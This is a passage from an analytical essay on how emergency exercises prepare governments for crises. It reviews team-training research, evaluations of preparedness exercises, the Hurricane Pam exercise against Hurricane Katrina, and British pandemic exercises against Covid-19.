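Working from the same theory, Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke found that drone crews with changed membership were more stable and more adaptive than crews that stayed together, although one would expect people who had already worked together to do better. *Team coordination dynamics* (2010) reports the experiment, in which three-person crews came back for a second session. Some members returned to their old team, and others joined a team of different people. During the missions the researchers set up "roadblocks", unexpected changes in the task. *Better Teamwork Comes From Facing Challenges*, the Association for Psychological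 Science's summary for general readers, gives enemy activity and faults in the communications system as examples. The more stable a team was, the more roadblocks it overcame.

Emergency managers usually want people from different agencies to know one another before a disaster, and this experiment isn't a good reason to give that up. Everyone in the mixed teams had trained on the same simulator for the same task, so they lacked only personal familiarity. A police commander and a public health official meeting for the first time have a harder problem, because they may use different words for the same thing and may not know what the other is allowed to order. The researchers also found the difference between mixed and intact teams only when they analysed how coordination fluctuated over time, not with the traditional approach. Still, given this result, an agency that always seats the same eight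 people in its crisis cell could try swapping some of them for trained deputies at each exercise. This would also prepare it for a night when half of the eight are away.

### Errors, varied practice and new tasks

Research on *error management training* provides evidence from many more people. In ordinary, error-avoidant training, learners follow step-by-step instructions to the correct solution. In error management training, they work out the task on their own, and the trainer tells them to expect mistakes and learn from them. *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, a dissertation at the University of Giessen in Germany, compares the two. The error-avoidant group did better during the training, but the error management group did better on new tasks afterwards.

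The dissertation also reports that, among people who had learned to avoid errors, those with higher cognitive ability did better on the new tasks. Ability did not predict performance among people who had learned through errors. This would matter to a crisis team, which is made up of whoever is on duty and cannot select its members for cognitive ability.

A combined analysis of 23 experiments with 1,981 people, in the same dissertation, found that error management training had an average advantage of 0.44 standard deviations, meaning that the average person trained this way did better than about two thirds of those trained otherwise. When the analysis was expanded to 24 experiments and 2,183 people, the average stayed at 0.44, but it was 0.80 for tasks whose structure differed from anything in the training. With an advantage of that size, the average trained person does better than almost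 four fifths of the comparison group. Training is hardest to transfer to such tasks, which are the kind a government faces in an unlisted crisis.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to crisis exercises, because most of these experiments taught people to use computer software. Three others used a computerised decision task and three used electronic database searches. Most participants were university students, and nearly all the experiments took place in a laboratory. The comparison groups always had some other training, so these studies, like the drone experiment, cannot show whether any method was worse than no training.

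The combined analysis also found a larger benefit, 0.57, on tasks that give clear feedback. Someone who inserts a table in the wrong place on a page sees the mistake at once. A minister who orders the wrong shutdown in a tabletop exercise sees the mistake only if the organisers have worked out the consequences and report them in the next inject. Most decisions in a discussion-based exercise have no visible result, so participants can make repeated mistakes without learning from them. Organisers who want people to learn from errors would have to plan the consequences of bad decisions as carefully as the story.

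Research on simple movements gives similar results. Shea and Morgan (1979) had people learn three movement tasks, either in blocks, finishing one before starting the next, or in random order. Those who practised in blocks did better during practice, but those who practised in random order did better on a later, different task, most clearly when it also came in random order. This agrees with Borell and Eriksson's variation theory, which predicts that people generalise from contrasts between cases, though arm movements are very different from emergency management.

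In all these experiments, performance during practice was a poor guide to later performance, and sometimes those who did worse in practice did better afterwards. Organisations often judge an exercise by how well it went, but participants in an exercise where every agency follows its plan and finishes on time may be less ready for a surprise than those whose exercise went badly and who had to recover. Testing staff also conflicts with giving them useful practice, because staff who believe they are being examined will avoid errors. An agency that wants both may have to hold separate exercises and tell people which kind they are attending.

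### Emergency medical teams

In *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training*, David, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026) studied emergency medical teams, whose work is much closer to crisis response than that of drone crews or software learners. They recorded how the teams coordinated before and after a series of simulation training sessions, noting at each moment who was speaking, whether the person was passing on information or prompting an action, and whether they did so explicitly or implicitly. They then calculated the *entropy* of these records, a measure of how unpredictable a sequence is, over a short moving window of time. Low entropy meant that the team was coordinating in a regular way, and peaks marked the moments when the old pattern was breaking up. David and colleagues call the orderly periods *equilibrium* and the disorderly ones *ataxia*.

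The high-performing teams switched between order and disorder more often than the low-performing ones, but they spent more time in order. In the disorderly periods, they kept using standard procedures while members spoke up unprompted and watched what the others were doing. Members of the low-performing teams showed less initiative.

The good teams improvised, but soon after each disruption they went back to standard procedure or settled into a new arrangement. A programme made up only of surprises would train only part of what they did. The all-hazards planner's insistence on routine functions, such as a standard way to hand over a patient or confirm an order, therefore seems justified, and so does the practice of disturbing those routines. David and colleagues warn that a team becomes brittle if it stays in its routine too long and may fall apart if it cannot get out of disorder.

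The comparison between high and low performers is a correlation. Skilled teams may reorganise more often because they are skilled, in which case teaching a weak team to reorganise would not make it a strong one. The drone experiment is better evidence on whether such teaching works, because the researchers decided which teams got which training, though the medical teams better show that the pattern exists among practitioners.

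### From three people to a government

A drone crew is smaller than a government, and its members also share one goal and agree on who may fly the aircraft. At the Nanticoke fire, many of the hundreds of organisations on the site had their own legal powers and their own superiors. A three-person crew can work around a failed line between navigator and pilot in a minute or two, but an energy ministry that cannot reach the regulator with the power to shut down a plant may need a lawyer to find another way. Practice in rerouting messages may help officials notice the problem sooner, but it doesn't give them the legal power to shut down the plant.

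The surprises were also milder than those that worry AI planners. The crews met new events in a task they had learned, with the same screens and the same aim. In an AI critical period, officials might not agree on what the task is. If banks fail after strange trading by AI systems, someone has to decide whether it is a market crash, an attack or a loss of control before anyone knows which skills are relevant. The experimenters also designed the roadblocks in advance, whereas an opponent could watch the response and adapt.

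Some lessons may still carry over to larger groups. Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who were expert at tying their own shoes had to tie a knot in pairs, each holding one lace in one hand. The pairs were slow, and needed about 20 attempts to approach the speed each person had alone. Their hands tended to fall into the same rhythm, although the task required them to move independently. Individual skill did not make them skilled as a pair until they had practised together. Coordination is unlikely to be easier for a ministry and an AI company, so separate drills inside each organisation, however good, can't replace a joint exercise.

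Governments shouldn't use the laboratory figures in their budgets. An advantage of 0.80 standard deviations on an unfamiliar software task does not imply that a varied exercise programme would save a given number of lives or hours. The experiments make it likely that varied and disrupted practice transfers better than repetition of one script, but they don't show how much better, or whether the effect holds when the team consists of forty agencies.

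### What evaluators of real exercises measure

Evaluations of real exercises could in principle fill this gap, because they study the organisations that will have to respond. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues, 2010) examined what such exercises had achieved. Participants understood their roles and responsibilities better and were more confident in their legal and operational authority, and coordination between agencies improved. The exercises also exposed the same weaknesses in many places: unclear leadership, poor use of the command system, weak communication of risks to the public, too little capacity for disease surveillance and laboratory work, and inadequate plans for a surge of patients. Larger and more diverse communities had further difficulties with communication.

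About half of these weaknesses fall under Quarantelli's organising tasks. Others, such as too little laboratory capacity, would matter much less in a flood. So the exercises uncovered both general and hazard-specific gaps, and agencies that had only practised for storms would probably have missed the laboratory shortage. Biddinger and colleagues asked for reliable measures of performance, and much of the later literature shows the need for them.

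Exercises are most commonly evaluated with a questionnaire at the end. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes national pandemic tabletop exercises in the Cook Islands, Costa Rica, Lebanon and Mongolia. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of participants agreed that they were now better prepared for a future health emergency. In Costa Rica and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent responded positively about the exercise's value for coordination between sectors and for communicating with the public. Participants in Lebanon, who gave written or spoken comments instead of ratings, were also positive, and they asked for more concrete pandemic plans and regular exercises at several levels of government. That request is much more useful to a planner than the percentages, because nearly everyone who spends a day at a well-run exercise will say that it helped.

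The review *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* includes studies that went a little further. In Cathcart's American study from 2018, 120 people rated their own skills at 2.2 out of 5 before training and 4.0 afterwards. At a later follow-up the average was 4.3, but only 59 of the 120 answered. Chandler's study from 2008 used a 15-question knowledge test, on which the average score rose from 72 to 94. Supervisors also said that the course had improved people's work. A test is better evidence than self-rated readiness, since people can fail it. But someone who can name the chain of command on paper may still not reach the right person in a real crisis.

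*Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, a rapid evidence assessment of 36 studies on training nurses, found that the studies' outcome measures varied widely. They included readiness, confidence, knowledge, technical skill and psychological preparedness, and a smaller set of studies looked at ethics or work between professions. When one study reports confidence and another reports test scores, researchers cannot pool the results to find out which kind of training works best.

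Even studies with stronger designs have tended to rely on participants' own views to measure outcomes. Perry (2004) ran a quasi-experiment, a comparison without random assignment, on an airport drill with actors as casualties. He measured how participants perceived their knowledge and teamwork.

Operations-based exercises should give stronger evidence. A systematic search of the health literature found 37 such exercises in 36 reports. The reviewers grouped the results under plans and protocols, clinical skills, decontamination, resources and communication. Many evaluators recorded observable results, such as whether staff sorted casualties correctly, followed the protocol or had enough equipment. These are better measures than a questionnaire, but they all describe the exercise itself, and none of the review's headings covered what participants did in a later emergency.

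All 37 exercises had a definite threat. Eighteen covered mass casualties from causes such as explosions or crashes, 15 covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) events, and four covered infectious disease. Thirteen of the 15 CBRN exercises took place in the United States. No one checked how a team in these exercises performed against a threat that was not on its list of expected threats.

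### Following people after the exercise

Long follow-ups are rare and hard to carry out. In 2019, about 300 participants and facilitators took part in a field simulation of a disease outbreak at Namanga, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. According to *Evaluation of a cross-border field simulation exercise on the response to outbreaks*, 121 of them filled in a survey at the time. In 2022, the evaluators emailed the 171 people whose addresses they still had, and 57 replied, about one in five of those who had taken part.

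| Respondents who agreed that the exercise had... | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| let them test their capacity to respond | 69.3% | 77.6% |
| improved their understanding of emergency roles | 60.7% | 93.9% |
| helped their organisation find strengths and gaps | 78.6% | 68.8% |
| left their organisation better prepared | 56.8% | 45.6% |

The data cannot show whether people came to value the exercise after going through the Covid-19 pandemic, as the second row might suggest. Both surveys were anonymous, so the evaluators could not match individuals' answers, and the 57 people who replied after three years were probably those who remembered the exercise most warmly. Even in this group, fewer than half said that their organisation was better prepared (last row). Individuals may have kept what they learned while their organisations changed little, which would fit Quarantelli's complaint that agencies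 treat the work as finished once the plan is written.

A better follow-up would compare people who had exercised with similar people who had not, during the same real event. This is seldom possible because emergencies are rare, researchers cannot choose where they happen, and staff change jobs before one occurs. *Measuring healthcare preparedness*, a 2012 commentary, states that "the science of preparedness is in its infancy" despite billions of dollars of spending, and that only a handful of countries have faced enough disasters to learn from repetition. It concludes that it is therefore hard to link any form of preparation to fewer deaths or injuries. Official inquiries supply some of the missing evidence, because investigators can compare what an agency had rehearsed with what it then did, but each inquiry covers a single event and has no comparison group.

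### Comparing general with scenario-specific exercises

None of the evaluations above compared an all-hazards programme with a scenario-specific one. The nearest attempt is *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012), in which Israeli researchers asked whether hospitals that are well prepared for one kind of emergency are also well prepared for others. They considered mass casualty events, chemical and toxic events, and biological events such as pandemics. As the title indicates, they think the evidence supports the all-hazards approach.

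A correlation between types of preparedness would not prove that general preparation works. Practice for a bombing may help a hospital handle a chemical release, but a hospital with an energetic director, a large budget and low staff turnover will probably be better prepared for everything, even if none of its practice transfers. The two explanations are especially hard to separate in Israel because, according to the commentary, its system includes procedures and drills for most conceivable events. A hospital there that scores well on chemical releases has probably rehearsed them. The measures in this research also rest on expert opinion about what makes a hospital prepared. Many of those experts have direct experience of mass casualty events, so their judgement is valuable, but the scores do not measure how patients fared.

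A direct test would not be hard to design. A government could randomly assign thirty districts of similar size to three groups of ten. One group would rehearse a single detailed scenario twice, one would go through two contrasting scenarios with disruptions, and one would carry on as usual. Six months later every district would face two unannounced exercises, one on the detailed scenario and one on a threat that nobody had rehearsed. Assessors who did not know the groups would record how long each district took to settle who was in charge, identify the threat and warn the public. Both exercises are needed because supporters of specific rehearsal would expect it to do better on the familiar scenario, and the unfamiliar one would show whether it left districts less able to handle other threats. Comparison with the group that carried on as usual could establish whether a rehearsed script can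 do harm, which none of the laboratory experiments could show.

Cost is a weak excuse for not running such a trial. A trial in thirty districts would have needed only a tiny part of the money that Congress provided for state and local preparedness in 2005. A more likely obstacle is that the results could show an agency, and anyone else who read them, that its usual exercises don't work.

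## Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans on 29 August 2005, investigators could compare a rehearsal with the real event unusually closely. Thirteen months earlier, more than 300 officials had met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to work through a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded the same city to about the same depth. The response to Katrina still went badly, although some ideas from Pam helped. This suggests that the difficulty of predicting the event is not the main weakness of scenario-specific exercises.

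### An exercise to write a plan

Louisiana's planners began work after Hurricane Georges headed for the state in September 1998 and turned away at the last moment. The next year state and federal officials met to consider what would have happened if it had not turned, and in August 2000 Louisiana asked FEMA to pay for a plan. FEMA funded some preliminary studies in 2001 but did not pay for the planning itself until 2004. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the 2006 report on Katrina by the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, attributes the delay to FEMA's transfer of staff to homeland security work, its shortage of money and its disagreement with the state about the scope of the project.

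The planners then had to spend the money by the end of September 2004, and they wanted to finish before the hurricane season reached its peak in August. Normally a small group writes a plan, staff train on it, and an exercise tests it. Madhu Beriwal, whose company IEM ran Pam for FEMA, said at the committee's hearing, *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), that this process takes two and a half to four and a half years. IEM had 53 days before the opening session. The organisers therefore held the exercise first and had the participants write the plan during it. Sean Fontenot, the state's head of planning, disagreed at first but changed his mind when he learned that the people writing the plan would include those who would have to carry it out.

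Fontenot (2006) wrote in his statement for the hearing that he had wanted 14 days with everyone present, but FEMA's headquarters thought that too expensive. The organisers settled for eight days, 16 to 23 July. For the first three, only FEMA and state officials met, to discuss the period before the storm reached land. The full group met for the other five days, with staff from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and five volunteer organisations.

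Each of the five days began with a weather briefing from the National Weather Service and an account by IEM of the damage so far, after which participants went to their rooms. Six rooms each kept one subject all week, such as search and rescue, shelter or temporary medical care. Three others took a new subject each day, for example how to pump the water out of the city. Each room had a facilitator and a note-taker, and its participants had to write a set portion of the plan by the end of the day. The organisers hoped for a "70% start" on a plan and were not testing anything, so nobody evaluated the participants' performance. In FEMA's classification this was closer to a workshop than to a drill or a functional exercise.

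Fontenot asked the National Weather Service for a slow-moving Category 3 storm to show that a hurricane below the top two categories could be catastrophic. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), a press release from the last day, described winds of 120 mph, up to 20 inches of rain, a storm surge that topped the levees, and more than a million people evacuated. The Senate committee put Pam's predicted deaths at 67,000, while IEM's own figure was 61,290. IEM had checked its estimates with the parishes' emergency managers because the organisers feared that participants would spend the week arguing about numbers they did not believe. Some federal participants still thought the death toll was too high.

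To save money, the organisers had also dropped several subjects, including evacuation before the storm. Other studies and the state's own plans already covered evacuation, and the state believed this part was under control. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Susan Collins, said that the state had also excluded the possibility that the levees would break, rather than water just flowing over them.

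### How close the scenario came

For the hearing, Beriwal (2006) compared IEM's projections with what was then known about Katrina. Most of the figures below come from her statement.

| | Pam | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Direct hit on New Orleans | About 15 miles to the east |
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Water in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in places |
| Levees | Water flowed over them | Water flowed over them, and some broke |
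| People displaced for the long term | 1.1 million from Louisiana | About 1 million from the Gulf Coast, mostly from Louisiana |
| Customers or residents without electricity in Louisiana | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| In public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| Left the area before landfall | 36% | 80 to 90% |
| Deaths | 61,290 | About 1,100 known in Louisiana by January 2006, with over 3,000 people missing |

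The largest error is in the last row. In its final report, *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), the committee put the deaths in all states at more than 1,500. Beriwal attributed most of the gap to the evacuation, and a rough calculation supports this. If 36 per cent of the 1.9 million residents and tourists had left, about 1.2 million would have remained, and 61,290 deaths would be about one in twenty of them. If 80 to 90 per cent had left and the same share of the others had died, Katrina would have killed between about 9,600 and 19,200 people in the area. Even if everyone then missing was dead, the toll in Louisiana was about 4,100. The remaining difference must come from the storm's path, the rescues or an overestimate by IEM.

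Pam's predicted death toll may also have proved wrong partly because it encouraged evacuation. Beriwal argued that officials pushed harder for people to leave because they remembered the prediction, and New Orleans did order its first mandatory evacuation. But she gave most of the credit to the forecasters and the news media, and the director of the National Hurricane Center had telephoned the governors himself. Nobody can say how many people would have left without the exercise.

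Pam's scenario did not include a levee break. Water stops flowing over an intact levee when the surge falls, but it keeps flowing through a gap until someone closes it or the water levels on both sides are equal. During Katrina, two of the city's drainage canals failed at their foundations. According to the committee's *Overview* of its conclusions, no responsible agency had a plan for a broken levee, partly because the agencies disagreed about who should repair it. Participants in Pam could have found this out by asking who would close the gap. The omission can't explain the shortage of boats, buses or working radios, because Pam's scenario included enough flooding to require most of the same tasks apart from the repair.

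### From the draft to landfall

IEM produced a 120-page draft plan on 6 August 2004. The organisers had scheduled another session for September but postponed it when FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel. Fontenot explained that FEMA was using money left over at the end of the year, which federal budget rules did not allow it to spend on federal travel. The committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying for the travel itself. About 100 officials met in late November to continue work on shelter, housing and medical care, and IEM published the collected drafts in January 2005. The next session did not take place until late July.

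Fontenot rewrote Louisiana's emergency plan so that each state agency would match its federal counterpart. The only function that changed hands was transport, which moved from the National Guard to the Department of Transportation and Development. The committee found that the department did nothing to prepare for this role before Katrina.

The July 2005 session was about transport. Participants noted that planning for buses and passengers was "less than 10% done". New Orleans's head of emergency preparedness told the group that the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and that its talks with other transport companies were unfinished. The group drew up a timeline under which 600 buses and 1,200 drivers would be in place 50 hours before landfall. That may have been far too few buses, since a FEMA transport supervisor had calculated that they would need 5,000 a day.

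About 80 officials met again on 23 and 24 August to work on medical care. On 27 August, two days before landfall, IEM hurriedly delivered the draft transport plan to FEMA. By the plan's timeline, the buses should have been ready that morning. In *Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina*, an online talk later that year, Beriwal (2005) called the plan "version 1.0" and said that Katrina had required version 10.0. Nobody had trained on it or rehearsed it. Fairley (2006), who helped run the project for FEMA's regional office, described it as a framework for developing a plan.

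### What officials used from Pam

FEMA staff consulted the Hurricane Pam drafts as Katrina approached. Michael Brown, then FEMA's director, recalled that "the Hurricane Pam book was flying everywhere". On the night of 28 August, the manager on duty at the federal coordination centre and her colleagues searched the drafts for tasks assigned to federal agencies. She reported that the agencies had not yet dealt with a number of them. The drafts were useful as a checklist, but with landfall hours away there was little time to complete the tasks.

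The best evidence for officials who think that Pam saved lives comes from search and rescue. Participants in the exercise devised the *lily-pad* method. Rescuers would take people from flooded houses to the nearest dry ground and go straight back for others, while a second group moved the rescued people to medical staging areas, where staff would sort them by need. Crews used the method during Katrina, and Beriwal estimated that they rescued between 65,000 and more than 100,000 people by boat and helicopter. The committee's count was about 60,000. Two of the three staging areas planned in Pam opened, and the New Orleans airport effectively served as the third.

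The committee judged the lily-pad method only half successful. Crews took many people to dry ground where nobody was waiting for them, and some spent days there without food or water because no ground transport came. Moving them onward depended on buses, and the bus section was the least finished part of the plan. The medical drafts had a similar gap. Pam's participants had expected hospitals to lose power and run out of fuel, but they never worked out how to move the patients through the floodwater. On the morning of landfall, the federal health desk confirmed by email that nobody had finished this part of the plan.

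Beriwal also quoted a federal official's guess that responders used almost 75 per cent of the plan "to a greater or lesser degree". That is weak evidence, because it counts an idea that responders tried once the same as one that worked, and because her company had written the plan. Some local changes are easier to check. Jesse St. Amant, who ran emergency preparedness in Plaquemines Parish, south-east of the city, sent an evacuation guide to every household about a month before Katrina and told the committee that this was a result of Pam. He thought the exercise had been a success in his parish.

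### Knowing about a need and being able to meet it

The Senate committee concluded in its *Findings* that Pam had warned FEMA's leaders, but that they failed to train or equip staff for the likely operations, arrange adequate transport contracts in advance, or place communications equipment where crews would need it. The House Select Committee also found that all levels of government had recognised the danger when they held Pam.

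An accurate scenario can show planners what they will need, but they still have to hire the drivers, buy the boats and practise with both. IEM had estimated that a storm like Pam would require 20,000 rescue missions by boat. When Katrina struck, the New Orleans fire department had no boats and the police had five, because the city had repeatedly refused both departments money for boats. The Louisiana National Guard did have boats and high-water vehicles, but it kept many of them at a barracks in one of the lowest parts of the city, where the flood made them unusable. The Guard had known for years that the city lay in a bowl, and a more precise forecast of the water level would hardly have helped.

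The same gap appeared in the evacuation. A study published by FEMA's regional office in 2002 had found that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own. The city's emergency plan included a commitment to help such people leave, but no arrangements for doing so. Louisiana achieved the largest evacuation of a threatened population up to that time, mostly because people with cars drove away. The evacuation rate in the table does not show that some people had no way to leave.

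The US Coast Guard is the clearest contrast. It moved its vessels and aircraft out of the storm's reach, returned as soon as conditions allowed and rescued more than 33,000 people. The committee credited its extensive planning and training for disasters. Its crews already performed rescues for a living, so they could act on a warning that the fire department lacked the means to act on. This suggests that existing capability mattered more than the accuracy of the exercise scenario. However, water rescue is routine work for the Coast Guard, and agencies facing an unfamiliar task could not have prepared so easily.

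### Command and communications

Another explanation is that command and communications failed in ways that no hurricane scenario would have fixed. There is a good deal of evidence that they failed. Telephones and radios failed across the region, and St. Amant told the hearing that the satellite phones the state eventually delivered did not work. Senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security received many reports of flooding on the day of landfall but did not grasp the crisis until the next morning. The department's secretary, Michael Chertoff, did not appoint an official to oversee the federal response until 36 hours after landfall. He chose Brown, who reported to the White House and deliberately withheld key information from Chertoff's department. The department also argued with the Department of Justice over which of them led federal law enforcement.

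Command, communications and security are among Quarantelli's response-generated demands. Pam's organisers had put off all three until later, and the sessions never reached them. Beriwal named the same three when asked, after Katrina, what it would have been good to address.

But the second part of the explanation doesn't follow. The organisers could have rehearsed command and communications using Pam's own storm, and its detail would have helped. In the scenario, the flood had already incapacitated local emergency crews and left officials without a clear picture of events. An organiser could have announced that the telephones were dead and asked the parishes how they would call for help. The organisers spent the available days on rescue, shelter and housing because they wanted to deal with human needs first. That was a reasonable choice for an eight-day session with more sessions to follow,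 though in hindsight it was a bad one.

Pam's value also depended on who attended. Mark Wallace, who had helped design the exercise, told the committee's investigators that the absence of key decision-makers greatly reduced its value. If FEMA's director, the governor and the mayor had taken part, he said, they could have reached binding agreements and would have understood their responsibilities better. Having senior officials attend would probably bring these benefits in any scenario. Still, an exercise might not have changed Brown's behaviour. The committee found that he was hostile to the federal response plan, and that some of Chertoff's advisers knew it.

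The House's Select Committee criticised the general approach more directly, complaining that "one-size-fits-all plans proved impervious to clear warnings of extraordinary peril". Cities usually ask the state for help, and the state asks Washington. In a catastrophe, as Quarantelli would predict, local officials may be too overwhelmed to ask. The federal plan had an annex that let agencies send help without waiting for a request, but it was useful only if a senior official recognised that the situation called for it, and Chertoff did not activate it.

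### Which explanation fits best

The record best supports the Senate committee's explanation, though the others are partly right. Officials knew about the missing drivers, the residents without cars and the hospitals, and most failures occurred where nobody had turned that knowledge into equipment, contracts or practised routines. Pam's defenders are right that the work was useful, and the committee agreed with them about the rescue method and the medical staging areas. Command and communications also failed, but Pam's organisers had postponed those subjects, so those failures are not evidence against rehearsing a specific storm.

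Katrina does not show whether a general programme would have done better. FEMA had committed more than $1.5 million to Pam by late August 2005, and nobody knows what the same money would have achieved if Louisiana had spent it on radios, joint command exercises or boats. Katrina also did not test a finished scenario-specific programme, because the participants had never practised the plan they were writing, so it gives little information about transfer. It was an easy case for prediction, since forecasters had records of earlier storms and models of the surge, and officials had expected this disaster for years. Planners facing an unfamiliar threat would not have that advantage, and even with it, Pam's planners had no drivers when Katrina struck.

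## Influenza exercises and the Covid-19 pandemic

The Hurricane Pam scenario closely matched the storm that came. British planners had prepared for years for an influenza pandemic, and their exercises rehearsed an emergency similar to the coronavirus pandemic that arrived in early 2020. Much of the work was the same for either virus. Hospitals needed beds and protective equipment, employers had to manage with many staff absent, and local authorities had to deal with a large number of deaths. The main differences came at the start. Influenza passes from one person to the next in about three days, so contact tracers rarely catch up with it, but governments can stockpile antiviral drugs and adapt existing vaccines. Covid-19 took a little longer to pass on, which gave tracers a better chance, but doctors at first had no vaccine and no proven drug.

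In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the UK was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". But the report lists five past exercises on coronaviruses, so the choice of virus can't fully explain why the UK was poorly prepared.

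### Two worst cases and the gap between them

The UK government bases its emergency planning on a national risk assessment. For each group of similar risks, officials write one *reasonable worst-case scenario*, a challenging but plausible version of the risk, and departments plan for it. In 2014 and 2016, a scenario had to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, and its consequences had to be typical enough to represent the group. Officials meant the scenarios as planning aids and said they were not predictions. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, was concerned in 2010 that people would take them for predictions.

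Two of these scenarios covered infectious disease, one for an influenza pandemic and one for any other new disease. In the table, casualties are people who are harmed but survive.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
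| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, even with lockdowns and vaccines. That was over a thousand times the 2019 assessment's figure for a new disease other than influenza, and a little over a quarter of its figure for influenza. Covid-19 was therefore closer in scale to the assessment's influenza pandemic, but the assessment had assumed that scale depended on the type of virus.

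The figure for influenza reflected the view of experts throughout the Western world that it was the greatest large-scale threat to health. Officials based the figure for other diseases on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, in which a new coronavirus killed 774 people worldwide and nobody in the UK. The health department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had called another such outbreak likely but said it could not estimate the impact. The assessment gave a figure anyway. Hallett considered it a significant error to rely on SARS alone, because planners concluded that a new virus other than influenza would never spread far enough to cause a pandemic.

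The two scenarios led to separate preparations. For dangerous new diseases, NHS England commissioned four treatment centres for airborne infections, with eight beds between them. For influenza, departments planned for mass sickness, absent staff and a surge of deaths. Nobody planned to test, trace and isolate hundreds of thousands of people, because planners assumed a new disease would not infect that many and did not expect to stop an influenza virus.

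Their pessimism came partly from the way officials had built the influenza scenario. The 750,000 deaths were roughly what would happen if nobody slowed the virus. That is a sensible way to measure a threat, since assuming a successful response would make the danger look small. But planners then treated the deaths as something to manage rather than prevent. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a failure of doctrine, and the epidemic modeller John Edmunds blamed the unmitigated scenario for it. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought officials should have considered how to stop a pandemic, but also needed a plan in case everything else failed.

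Between 2008 and 2019 the assessments also repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS, which nobody seems to have checked. When the inquiry asked for such a plan, it received only interim ones that public health agencies had written in 2003 and 2014 to guide their own response. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

### The exercise that nobody held

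Hallett's timeline of the main British exercises between 2003 and 2018 has thirteen entries. All but one, Broad Street in 2018, name a disease.

| | Limited outbreak | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | None | Winter Willow (2007), Taliesin (2009), Cygnus in Wales (2014), Silver Swan (2016), Cygnus (2016), Pica (2018) |
| Coronavirus | Shipshape (2003), Goliath (2003), Bennachie (2004), Alice (2016), Iris (2018) | None |
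| Ebola | Surge capacity exercise (2015) | None |

Officials rehearsed for coronaviruses nearly as often as for influenza, but in twelve exercises over fifteen years, no coronavirus outbreak grew into a pandemic and no influenza outbreak stayed small enough to contain. Participants therefore never saw the same type of virus at different scales, a contrast that variation theory treats as essential to learning. Without it, they had no particular reason to ask whether the measures they discussed for fifty patients would be needed for fifty thousand.

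Exercise Alice took place in London in February 2016 and concerned MERS, a coronavirus that has killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. In the scenario, three patients arrived in hospital, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants from the health department, NHS England and Public Health England asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed whether to isolate contacts by law or by request, and whether to put them in hotels. They agreed on twelve actions, including a plan to scale up a diagnostic test, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

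These actions covered a good part of what the government needed to have ready in January 2020, but the health department never assigned them to anyone. Its most senior official, Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of them. Nobody finished the paper on South Korea or the work on quarantine, and the department had paused a separate study of quarantine in East Asia to save staff time.

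More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. They came from the health department, twelve other departments, the devolved governments, the NHS and six prisons. The organisers built the exercise around four simulated meetings of COBR, where ministers and officials manage national emergencies. They set it in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. By then it was too late to stop the virus, so participants practised only how to cope with it.

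The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals and social care could not take on enough extra patients, and social care would need a great deal of support if hospitals moved patients into it to free beds. Departments planned in isolation. People relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the plans. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic.

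Hardly any of these lessons are specific to influenza. A care home that lacks staff will struggle in any pandemic, and so will a department that doesn't know another department's plans. This is evidence for the all-hazards approach, because an exercise about one disease exposed weaknesses that mattered in another. Officials didn't benefit much, though, because they had not fixed the weaknesses. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete across the UK.

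### How the lessons were lost

The follow-up to Cygnus began well. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed pandemic influenza with the ministerial committee responsible for threats and hazards. The committee agreed that the government should consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, study more radical ways to slow transmission, and base its planning on scenarios for different kinds of pandemic. It also launched a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work.

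The board's work plan left out all three of those points. It covered social care, surplus deaths, staff absence, a draft emergency law and a communications strategy. This work was worth doing but belonged to the old approach. The ministerial committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, because officials were busy with Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hancock said he had found the board's existence reassuring when he took office.

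Participants in Exercise Shipshape had already given the same warnings in June 2003, drawing attention to contact tracing, quarantine, health checks at the border, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes. Britain lacked most of these seventeen years later. Shipshape's scenario involved a coronavirus, so it was, if anything, a better match for Covid-19 than that of Cygnus. As with the missing bus drivers in New Orleans, officials knew about the problem and did not act on it.

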